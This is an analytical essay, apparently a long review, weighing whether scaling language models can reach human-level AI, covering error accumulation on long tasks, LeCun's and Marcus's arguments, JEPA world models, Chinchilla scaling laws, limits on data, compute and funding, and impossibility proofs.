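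*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 10 models and 23,392 attempts at tasks, concludes that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict, but its evidence is more mixed. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8 per cent of short tasks. With independent errors, it would have succeeded on 33 per cent of tasks four times as long, but it managed only 22.2 per cent. The average over all 10 models fell less than the same calculation predicts, from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 50.5 per cent on long ones, rather than to about 34 per cent. It then rose slightly, to 52.1 per cent, on very long tasks.

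AI agents can also recover from their mistakes, but not reliably. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agent still completed the task in 30.5 per cent of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5 per cent. A wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

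Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended heavily on feedback. Software agents often missed their own errors but recovered anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed the errors. Agents operating a computer more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck without such feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they try to correct it without outside help, and sometimes make it worse. The reply on LessWrong is right that a model can revise its errors, but none of this evidence suggests that a model alone catches close to 99 per cent of them.

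Developers can use a separate system to check a model's work. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to locate mistakes and used it to choose among an agent's attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent without any change to the agent.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further by checking every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their system sampled answers from a language model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples agree with each other, the vote picks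 the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives an error rate of about one in 970,000 per move and a 34 per cent chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. With the same model, a lead of four cuts the error rate to one in 96 million and raises the chance to 99 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues completed the whole puzzle without an error, using fairly small models.

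They supplied the division into steps in advance, and voting only works if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. *LEAD* (2026) describes a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer at a few hard steps, so extra votes do not correct it. Looking several moves ahead fixed some of the attempts that voting could not.

Researchers still disagree about how success rates fall as realistic tasks get longer. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It predicts that an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length will succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long. In 2026, Ord concluded instead that the risk per minute probably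 falls as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replied that success rates plotted against task length cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a constant risk of failure of 10 per cent a minute and the other half 1 per cent. Agents will fail most of the long hard tasks, so nearly all the successes at long lengths will be on easy ones, and the risk will seem to fall with length although it is constant in every task. To avoid this problem, Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks. For five leading models in an older set of data, the results were evidence against a constant or falling risk, but only under assumptions that Zhao could not check with the data. In a newer set, the answer depended on how researchers had obtained the human completion times.

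The formula shows that a system cannot produce correct work of unlimited length if it makes fatal errors at a constant rate and never repairs them, but this is not a proof about language models. People face the same limit, and they finish long projects by checking their work. The experiments show a serious weakness in models that work without checks, and written reasoning, feedback and voting have each reduced it.

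The formula can also support optimism about scaling. Sinha and colleagues note that a model with 99 per cent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one with 99.9 per cent accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point would look trivial on an ordinary test, but here it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

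### Fixed computation and the lack of search

A language model passes its text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. It uses the same number to finish "two plus two is" as to say whether a 50-digit number is prime, whereas a person could spend a second on the first question and a week on the second. LeCun listed this constant number of steps among his reasons for thinking that language models do not really reason.

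The limit applies to a single token. A model that writes out its working feeds each token back in as input for the next, so the number of steps grows with the length of the text. Sinha and colleagues measured how much this helps by asking models to add up dictionary entries in one turn and finding the longest list they added correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could not get beyond about six entries. With it, DeepSeek-R1 reached over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Addition is an imperfect test of steps that depend on one another, because a system could in principle add different parts of the list at the same time.

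Longer working also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so this reply to the fixed-computation argument seems to worsen the problem of accumulating errors. By LeCun's formula, 2,000 tokens of working with an error rate of 0.001 per token would succeed only 14 per cent of the time. In the experiment, however, writing more made long tasks possible, so the benefit of the extra computation outweighed the added risk.

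LeCun's more fundamental objection concerns search. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he said that solving a new problem requires one component that proposes solutions and another that checks them. A chess program, for example, tries out moves and scores the positions they lead to. A pure LLM generates one token after another and has no separate procedure for comparing complete answers.

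*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) supports part of this argument. It tested language-model agents in environments where nothing happened by chance, so bad luck could not explain a failure. Agents that reasoned one step at a time made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered. Agents given explicit lookahead, which follows each option forward and scores where it leads, stayed on a correct path for much longer and could recover from early errors.

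LeCun is therefore right that planning benefits from looking ahead, but the experiment also shows that developers can add lookahead to a language model. He accepts that some systems already generate many answers and pick the best, and told Manyika that these are "no longer pure LLMs" and use a very primitive kind of search. Such a system could reach human level without refuting his claim about pure LLMs, and companies don't have to limit themselves to pure LLMs.

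LeCun also objects that these mixed systems search through words. He thinks that people search through abstract ideas of a situation, and that machines should do the same. Someone planning a journey doesn't compose and compare thousands of paragraphs about it. This is a plausible reason to expect searching in text to be slow and require a lot of computation, but LeCun has not shown that it must fail.

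### The data a child sees

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. In the Harvard slides, he estimated that developers train a language model on 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it all. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second. The child has therefore received about 1.1 × 10^15 bytes of visual data, roughly 50 times as much as the model's text. He told Fridman that most human knowledge comes from observing the world and acting in it, and that language contains too little information for a model to learn how the world works.

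LeCun has since cut his estimate of the visual data a child receives to 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of his earlier figure, in an interview that the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in November 2026. Over 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, the child would take in about 115 terabytes, or 58 terabytes at 1 megabyte a second. He now estimates the training text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes, and rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes.

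The child's 50-to-1 lead has therefore shrunk to roughly a tie, but LeCun still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, so his conclusion can't depend much on the ratio. His remaining argument is that text leaves out the kind of knowledge people get from their senses, and counting bytes does little to support that.

Bytes are a poor measure of useful information. An hour spent looking at a bedroom wall delivers gigabytes to the brain and teaches a child almost nothing, while a page on Newton's laws holds the results of centuries of observation in a few thousand bytes. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checks the arithmetic and notes that the real information in a child's visual input is probably orders of magnitude lower than the raw figure. LeCun could reply that repetition is useful, since an infant learns that objects fall by watching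 many of them fall. That would be a good reply, but it concerns the content of the data rather than the amount.

People who are blind from birth develop human-level intelligence, so it doesn't require large amounts of visual data. This doesn't show that text would be enough, because blind people still move, touch things and hear. LeCun told Fridman that touch carries about as much data as vision, and hearing a little less.

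His examples of how fast people learn are better evidence. A 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and a 10-year-old can clear a dinner table on the first try. Machines have needed far more practice for such tasks, which shows that they learn inefficiently. A company that can afford the extra data may be able to accept that inefficiency.

The comparison also applies only to models that learn from text. LeCun's slides equate a child's 16,000 waking hours with the video uploaded to YouTube in 30 minutes, so there is no shortage of video. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that LeCun was still using the comparison in July 2026 to explain why his company, AMI Labs, builds world models. Whether other developers could add video to their existing models depends on his next argument.

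### Video and LeCun's alternative

A language model can't predict the next token with certainty, so it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which is possible because the vocabulary is finite. LeCun argues that nobody can do the same for video. Even a 100-by-100-pixel image in 256 shades of grey has about 10^24,000 possible versions, too many to list with a probability for each.

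Most of the detail is also unpredictable. LeCun gave Fridman the example of a camera panning around a room. A model might predict a wall and a light, but it can't predict what the painting on the wall looks like or the texture of the carpet. A generative model, which is trained to reproduce its data in full, has to guess all of this.

The number of possible images does not by itself rule out predicting video. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. Developers can apply the same method to video by cutting it into small squares and treating each square as a token. LeCun told Manyika that people have tried this and that it "doesn't work that well" because the details are unpredictable. He told Fridman that he and his colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory had tried for about 10 years to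 train systems to learn from video by predicting pixels, and he called the result a "complete failure".

Ten years of failure at a good laboratory is stronger evidence that the problem is hard than that nobody can solve it. LeCun's own experience is also a reason for caution. He told Manyika that he had concentrated on video and had not expected learning by prediction to succeed mainly with text. A model can also learn that the wall will still be there without predicting every thread of the carpet. Trying to predict the carpet may only waste computation, in which case the argument is about efficiency.

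LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what will happen and leaves out the details. It works like this:

1. A neural network called an encoder turns what the system has observed so far, x, into a list of numbers, s_x, that describes the situation.
2. An encoder turns what happens next, y, into a similar description, s_y.
3. A predictor takes s_x, the action a, and a variable z that stands for whatever the system can't know yet, such as which way another car will turn. From these it predicts s_y.
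4. Training adjusts the encoders and the predictor together to reduce the gap between the prediction and s_y.

A generative model has to reduce the error in its prediction of every pixel of y, while a JEPA's encoder can drop whatever is impossible to predict. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without using the position and speed of every molecule.

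A JEPA can make perfect predictions without learning anything if its encoder gives the same description to everything. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, LeCun proposes also training the system so that s_x and s_y contain as much information as possible about what it observes, and z contains as little as possible. Otherwise, the system could get the answer from z.

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, put this kind of world model at the centre of a complete agent. To plan, the agent starts from its description of the present, s_0, and considers a series of actions. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action, s_1, s_2 and so on, and a cost module scores how bad each state would be. The agent then searches for the actions that minimise the total cost, C(s_1) + C(s_2) + … + C(s_T). Engineers already control some machines this way.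 LeCun wanted to add a world model learned from observation and fixed costs that act as guardrails.

LeCun also wanted the agent to plan at several levels. His usual example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. At the top level, the plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. At the next level down, getting to the airport becomes the goal, and the plan is to go down to the street and find a taxi. The lowest levels cover standing up and opening the door. Nobody could plan the whole trip in advance as muscle movements. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels.

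Other parts of the design were incomplete too. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post about the 2022 paper, says the paper barely describes the configurator, the module that adjusts all the others for each task. The paper was a research plan, and LeCun's group has since worked on parts of it, including a video model called V-JEPA 2 in 2025.

According to the same post, LeCun's main complaint about existing AI was that it needed millions of trials to learn what people learn from a few examples. The post also points out that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could pick up new tasks from a handful of examples because it had learned to predict text so well. LeCun expects this benefit from a world model, but a language model already had some of it. JEPA may well be a better way to learn about the physical world, but that would not show that language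 models can't reach human-level AI.

### Marcus on generalising beyond the training data

Marcus's argument is older than any of LeCun's. In work from the late 1990s and in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that neural networks generalise well to cases that resemble their training examples but fail on those that don't, even when the rule is simple.

In one example, Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. A person who sees 0110 copied as 0110 and 1010 copied as 1010 will guess that the rule is to repeat the number, and will copy 1111 correctly. The network gave 1110. The part that produced the last digit had never needed to output a 1, and nothing the network had learned about the other digits carried over. He concluded that networks need explicit symbols and rules, like those in algebra or ordinary computer programs,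 as well as learned associations.

That small network could hardly have succeeded, because its design gave it no way to transfer what it had learned from one digit to another. Modern language models, by contrast, use the same parameters at every position in a text. They were also trained on so much text that few ordinary questions are entirely unlike it. Marcus's example shows how a network can fail, but it doesn't prove that large language models must fail in the same way.

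LeCun makes a related complaint about what he calls the "long tail" of unusual questions. Developers can train a model to answer common questions well, and he guessed in 2024 that these might make up 80 per cent of what people ask. But there is no end to the unusual ones, and he told Manyika that a system that had seemed amazingly smart can look "totally stupid" when asked one.

In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, the Google researcher Adam Brown answered that language models solve Olympiad mathematics problems that are not in their training data. This is good evidence against the view that the models only look up answers. Marcus could still say that a new Olympiad problem resembles old ones in style and method, but critics can say this about any success unless they state in advance which problems count as outside the training data.

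The Towers of Hanoi is a fairer test, because the rule is the same for 5 disks as for 20. In experiments from 2025 described by Meyerson and colleagues, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero with more. Marcus saw this as another failure to generalise. Sinha and colleagues thought the models knew the procedure, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed because small slips added up. The million-move solution favours Sinha and colleagues' explanation, because a language model chose every move correctly once its slips could be corrected by voting across several samples. This evidence is not conclusive, since people had divided the task into steps for the model.

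*LEAD* supports Marcus better. In Checkers Jumping, the model made the same mistake each time it reached a hard step, which looks more like a missing rule than a random slip. But the results show a gap only in the particular models tested, including OpenAI's o4-mini. To establish the architecture version of the argument, Marcus would have to identify something people can learn that no language model could learn from any amount of training.

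## Is there a known limit to what scaling can do?

LeCun and Marcus believe that the design of language models keeps them below human level. If they are right, the limit might show up in measurements of how the models improve as developers enlarge them, which researchers summarise in scaling laws. El Louadi cited the smooth curves of these laws as a reason for calm, while AI companies use the same curves to plan very expensive training runs.

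### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the model's average error in predicting the next token of a text. It is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trained on.
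- A/N^a is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra error that comes from limited training data.
- E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that is left because a writer could always have continued in several ways.

A, B, a and b are constants chosen to fit the experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues put b at about 0.28, so ten times as much data roughly halves the data term (10^−0.28 ≈ 0.52).

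The total error changes much less. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With their constants, its size term is 0.085, its data term is 0.142 and E is 1.693, for a total of 1.921. Ten times the data would cut the data term to 0.074 and reduce the total by less than 4 per cent, to 1.852. Another tenfold increase would reduce the total by about half as much. The formula has always predicted shrinking gains, so they are not a sign that scaling has stopped working.

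The formula replaced one from 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the computation to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, beat a model four times its size that was trained with the same amount of computation.

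Their own numbers also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and estimated b at 0.366 and E at 1.82. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that its fitting procedure had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, the error that more size and data could still remove from Chinchilla falls by about a third, from 0.227 to 0.157.

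Some later corrections are small. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that a popular shortcut for fitting the formula is biased even on perfect data. They estimated that the bias would waste about 6.5 per cent of the computation, or $1.4 million, for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, showed more basically that the formula treats repeated text as if it were new and can't represent a model that memorises a data set that is too small.

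The most serious problem is that curves can fit the same data equally well and still give very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that fit each set at least as well as the curve produced by the standard method. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest computation in the data. Depending on the set, equally good curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much computation they predicted was needed to reach the same error. Some of this spread arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But in an artificial data set, two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

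The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 300-fold increase takes three and a half years, and a factor of 14 to 146 amounts to 1.6 to 3.1 years. A forecast covering less than four years could therefore be off by most of that period, even if the formula has the right shape.

### Error on text and ability

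Even a perfectly accurate scaling law would not settle the dispute, because it predicts a model's error on text, and people want to know what the model will be able to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them. On the rest, it jumped suddenly, got worse, moved up and down, or showed no clear trend. The result also depended on details of the test. For example, performance on one set of commonsense questions followed an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another.

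Error and ability are still linked. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research showing that models trained on the same data with the same error on text have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. This is compatible with what Lourie and colleagues found, because error can be a good guide to which of two models is more capable even if we can't use it to predict what a model will do at a lower error than any model has reached.

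E is not a ceiling on intelligence either. If a text reads "the prime factors of this number are", the correct continuation is nearly certain for anyone who can do the arithmetic. A model whose error equaled E would have to predict such passages as well as anyone could, which seems to require a great deal of intelligence. But difficult passages are rare, so a model could fail on all of them and still have an average error very close to E. This is consistent with Marcus's view that models do well on familiar material and badly on unusual cases.

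### The supply of text

Developers could run out of human-written text to train on before they find out how far scaling can improve their models. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the public stock of usable human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens for the size of the stock.

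By a rough calculation, developers would reach this limit in two and a half years if training compute grows fivefold a year. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula gives a recommended ratio of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 2.7 × 10^28 operations for this model. That is 54 times the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, which used about 5 × 10^26.

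Developers could then repeat text, generate new text with models, or use other kinds of data. Villalobos and colleagues thought such methods might support further progress. Epoch AI estimated that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the available data, and its *AI in 2030* called the shortage of data "surmountable". These judgements concern methods that developers had not yet tried at the necessary scale.

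Developers can also learn more from each token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared training methods for developers with ample computation but a fixed amount of text. Better methods mainly reduced the constant B and left the exponent almost unchanged, at 0.23 to 0.24. When only B changes, the proportion of data saved is the same at every scale. A method that cut B by 30 per cent would reach the same error with 4.6 times less text, which would postpone the shortage by about as much as finding 4.6 times as much text. However, the experiments were small, and the prediction that the saving persists at larger scales comes from fitted curves.

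### Computing power, energy and money

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training runs have grown. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by lasting longer or using a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so their share could still rise, but not indefinitely. If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the next thousandfold increase would take 7.5 years instead of 4.3.

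Construction times might slow growth too. A data centre that needs more than a gigawatt usually takes years to build, and Epoch AI once expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030. But it now expects Hyperion to become the world's largest data centre at the start of 2028, with the computing power of 3.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest site in May 2026 had the equivalent of 760,000, and the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

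Energy has not stopped this expansion. The electrical capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its computing capacity has doubled every seven months, so its computation per watt has risen by about 40 per cent a year. All AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable with what the state of New York uses. That demand can strain local grids and delay particular projects, but it is still small enough that suppliers could meet several times as much.

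Money is likely to become a tighter limit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion at an annual rate, and Epoch AI found that this spending was growing fourfold a year. Three more years of that growth would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected capital spending by five of the largest technology companies to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. But after studying Anthropic in August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

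*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes an enormous commercial success. Natural text would run out at about the same time, and repeating this decade's growth in pretraining computation would then take until about 2050. The forecast is reasonable if revenue disappoints. But revenue depends on what the models can do by then, so we can't infer from the forecast whether they will reach human level before funding runs short.

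### Three ways to spend computation

The Chinchilla formula describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They can also use inference scaling, which lets a trained model do more computation while answering, for example by reasoning for longer.

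Ord is the best-known sceptic about the returns to scaling. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he wrote that the growth of pretraining, the most important trend in modern AI, had ended. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he then used graphs that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models, o1 and o3, to compare the alternatives to pretraining.

On AIME, a mathematics competition, letting a model use 100 times more computation while answering raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Because this gain was about half as large, Ord estimated that reinforcement learning would need to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more computation while answering.

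He then compared both with pretraining, which had grown about 100-fold between one generation of GPT models and the next. He calculated from other researchers' estimates that inference would have to grow about 1,000-fold to match such a jump. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten, so it would have to grow about 1,000,000-fold.

Scaling up reinforcement learning had looked cheap because developers had spent so little on it. If it costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by only about 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that its competitors were not far behind. He wrote that another jump or two might follow, but that most gains after that would have to come from longer reasoning,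 which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes the numbers. Ord had only a few data points from one company's graphs, and better training methods may have improved the returns since then. In one comparison, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1 and o3.

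Ord's result depends heavily on the slope. Doubling the slope for reinforcement learning would halve the number of zeros, so the 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold and the 1,000,000-fold increase would become 1,000-fold. Ord has good evidence that improving o1 and o3 through reinforcement learning took a lot of compute, but much weaker evidence that it must continue to take so much.

In the same reply, Epoch AI argues that longer reasoning doesn't stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by less, about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Falling costs make existing abilities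 more affordable, but they don't by themselves show that more computation will produce new ones.

### The ceiling in reinforcement learning

The clearest measured ceiling comes from reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve. In slightly simplified notation, the success rate after an amount of computation C is

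R = R_0 + (M − R_0) / (1 + (H/C)^k),

where R_0 is the success rate at the start, M is the ceiling, H is the computation that produces half the possible gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. If k is 1, a run achieves half the possible gain at H, 90 per cent of it at 9 times H and 99 per cent at 99 times H. After that, more computation is almost useless. The curve also predicted well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of a run and closely forecast the next 50,000.

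Developers moved this ceiling by changing the method, so it supports LeCun's argument less than it seems to. Calculating one part of the model with more precise numbers raised the ceiling, M, from 52 to 61 per cent of the problems, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Scores on any measure that stops at 100 per cent must also level off eventually, as El Louadi's MMLU scores did. The experiments show that one training method eventually stops improving one model, not that there is a ceiling for all methods and model sizes.

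Other developers report no levelling off. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of its model MAI-Thinking-1 for steady gains over thousands of steps, with each multiplication of computation by the same factor adding about the same number of points. The middle of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like this, so we can't tell from steady gains how far away the ceiling is.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained model usually solved more problems than the original when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had 1,024. This suggests that training made the model favor some of its existing strategies at the expense of others.

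The opposite happened on BoxNet, a planning task on which the original model rarely succeeded. Training raised its success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt, and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024 attempts. Across six benchmarks, about one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to prove that a strategy was new, and Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that strengthening rare strategies could widen the range of problems a model solves without adding new strategies. The distinction between new and rare strategies may matter less in practice than it seems, since a strategy that a model uses once in 100,000 attempts is of little use until training makes it common.

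### Whether slower pretraining counts against scaling

Slower gains from pretraining count against the narrow claim that developers can reach human-level AI just by training larger models on more text. LeCun usually attacks this claim, and Ord's analysis gives him some support. But more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are also forms of scaling, because they use extra computation without changing the model's basic design. To show that scaling as a whole is ending, a critic has to show that gains from all three are running out.

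The evidence that pretraining has stopped producing gains is also mixed. Epoch AI notes that models have been getting rapidly better at problems they must answer without writing out any reasoning. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to explain this improvement, which may partly depend on larger models. Better methods can also substitute for scale. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model matched its predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computation, according to Fortune (2026). That improvement came from changes to the model's design, training and data, so we can't infer much from it about the returns to scaling alone. But it does mean that AI can keep improving even if the supply of chips stays fixed.

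### Proofs of impossibility

A mathematical proof could settle whether scaling has a limit, which measurements can't do. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that creating human-level AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast for any realistic computer. In their argument, a learner receives examples of how people behave in different situations and has to produce a program that behaves similarly.

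*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) replies that the proof allows the examples to follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Some such patterns are practically impossible to learn, but human behaviour may not be one of them. Similarly, no program can shrink every possible file, but ordinary programs shrink English text easily because it is full of regularities. To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour has too little regularity to learn from. The paper doesn't prove that learning will succeed, and it agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable.

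If the proof did hold for every learner, it would be hard to explain how children learn to behave like other people from a limited number of examples. A defender of the proof could answer that evolution gave children a head start, but then developers might be able to build a similar head start into a machine. Building one in would be impossible only if the brain does something that no computer can do efficiently, and the proof doesn't show that.

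Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, have a sound proof of something much weaker. They define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's answer and the correct one, and prove that no language model can avoid them on every question that a computer could answer. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), the central argument uses a method called diagonalization, which runs roughly as follows:

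1. List all possible language models as M1, M2, M3 and so on, and all possible questions as Q1, Q2, Q3 and so on.
2. Define the correct answer to Q1 as something other than M1's answer, the correct answer to Q2 as something other than M2's answer, and continue down the list.
3. A computer can work out each correct answer by running the corresponding model and changing its output.
4. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

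The proof doesn't depend on how language models work. It applies equally to a list of LeCun's world-model systems, so it can't show that his design is better. The proof rules out a machine that never makes a mistake, but human-level AI doesn't have to meet that standard, because people can't answer every such question either.

The proof also leaves open how often the mistakes occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that they can be made very rare. Suppose that a model answers exactly one question of each possible length incorrectly. It makes infinitely many mistakes, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^50 possible questions of ten tokens, and the model is wrong about only one of them. Real models make far more mistakes than that.

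### What is established, extrapolated and unknown

Experiments have established that error on text falls smoothly with model size and data over the ranges tested, and that each further reduction requires a larger increase in them. Human-written text is finite, and spending can't keep growing fourfold a year for long. The dates when text or money will run short are extrapolations, as are Ord's 10,000-fold ratio and any forecast for models hundreds of times larger than those tested.

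Nobody knows what level of error in predicting text, if any, corresponds to human-level ability, or how far better methods and larger models can raise the ceiling in reinforcement learning. The argument that the architecture rules out general intelligence requires a ceiling below human level, and neither the measurements nor the proofs establish one. The case that scaling will succeed is also unproven, since it requires the measured trends to continue and the missing abilities to appear along the way.

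## Have language models stopped where the argument said they would?

Neither measurements nor proofs have established a ceiling below human level, so it is worth checking past predictions. LeCun and Marcus both named things that language models would fail to do, and several of those predictions can now be compared with results. One wrong prediction doesn't refute the claim that language models can't reach human level, because a critic can have a sound theory and choose a bad example. But a theory of what the models lack deserves less trust if predictions based on it are repeatedly wrong.

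### Predictions from 2020 to 2022

LeCun made his most specific prediction on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. His example was that when someone pushes a table, an object sitting on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a model as powerful as a "GPT 5000" was "never going to learn about this".

Chatbots now answer the question correctly. LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone writes the fact down, but many sentences depend on it, such as those about waiters walking carefully with full trays or someone bumping a table and spilling the coffee. A model that captures how supported objects move will predict such sentences better than one that doesn't, so it can learn the rule without reading an explanation of it.

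The interview became well known, so later models may have trained on the transcript, but memorising it wouldn't help them with a question about luggage on a moving train. Images might help, and developers train many models on images as well as text. The example therefore counts against LeCun's prediction about what future GPT models could learn, but less clearly against his view of what text contains.

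His later claim, that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI, is harder to test. In the interview that ITHome reported in November 2026, he didn't name any fact that such a model couldn't learn.

In the 2022 conversation, LeCun also ranked the problems that AI researchers had to solve. He argued that whatever separates human intelligence from that of other animals, which many people think is language and logical reasoning, can't be very complicated because it appeared within the last million years and involves less than 1 per cent of the genome. He ranked it number 634 and the basic physics of the world number one.

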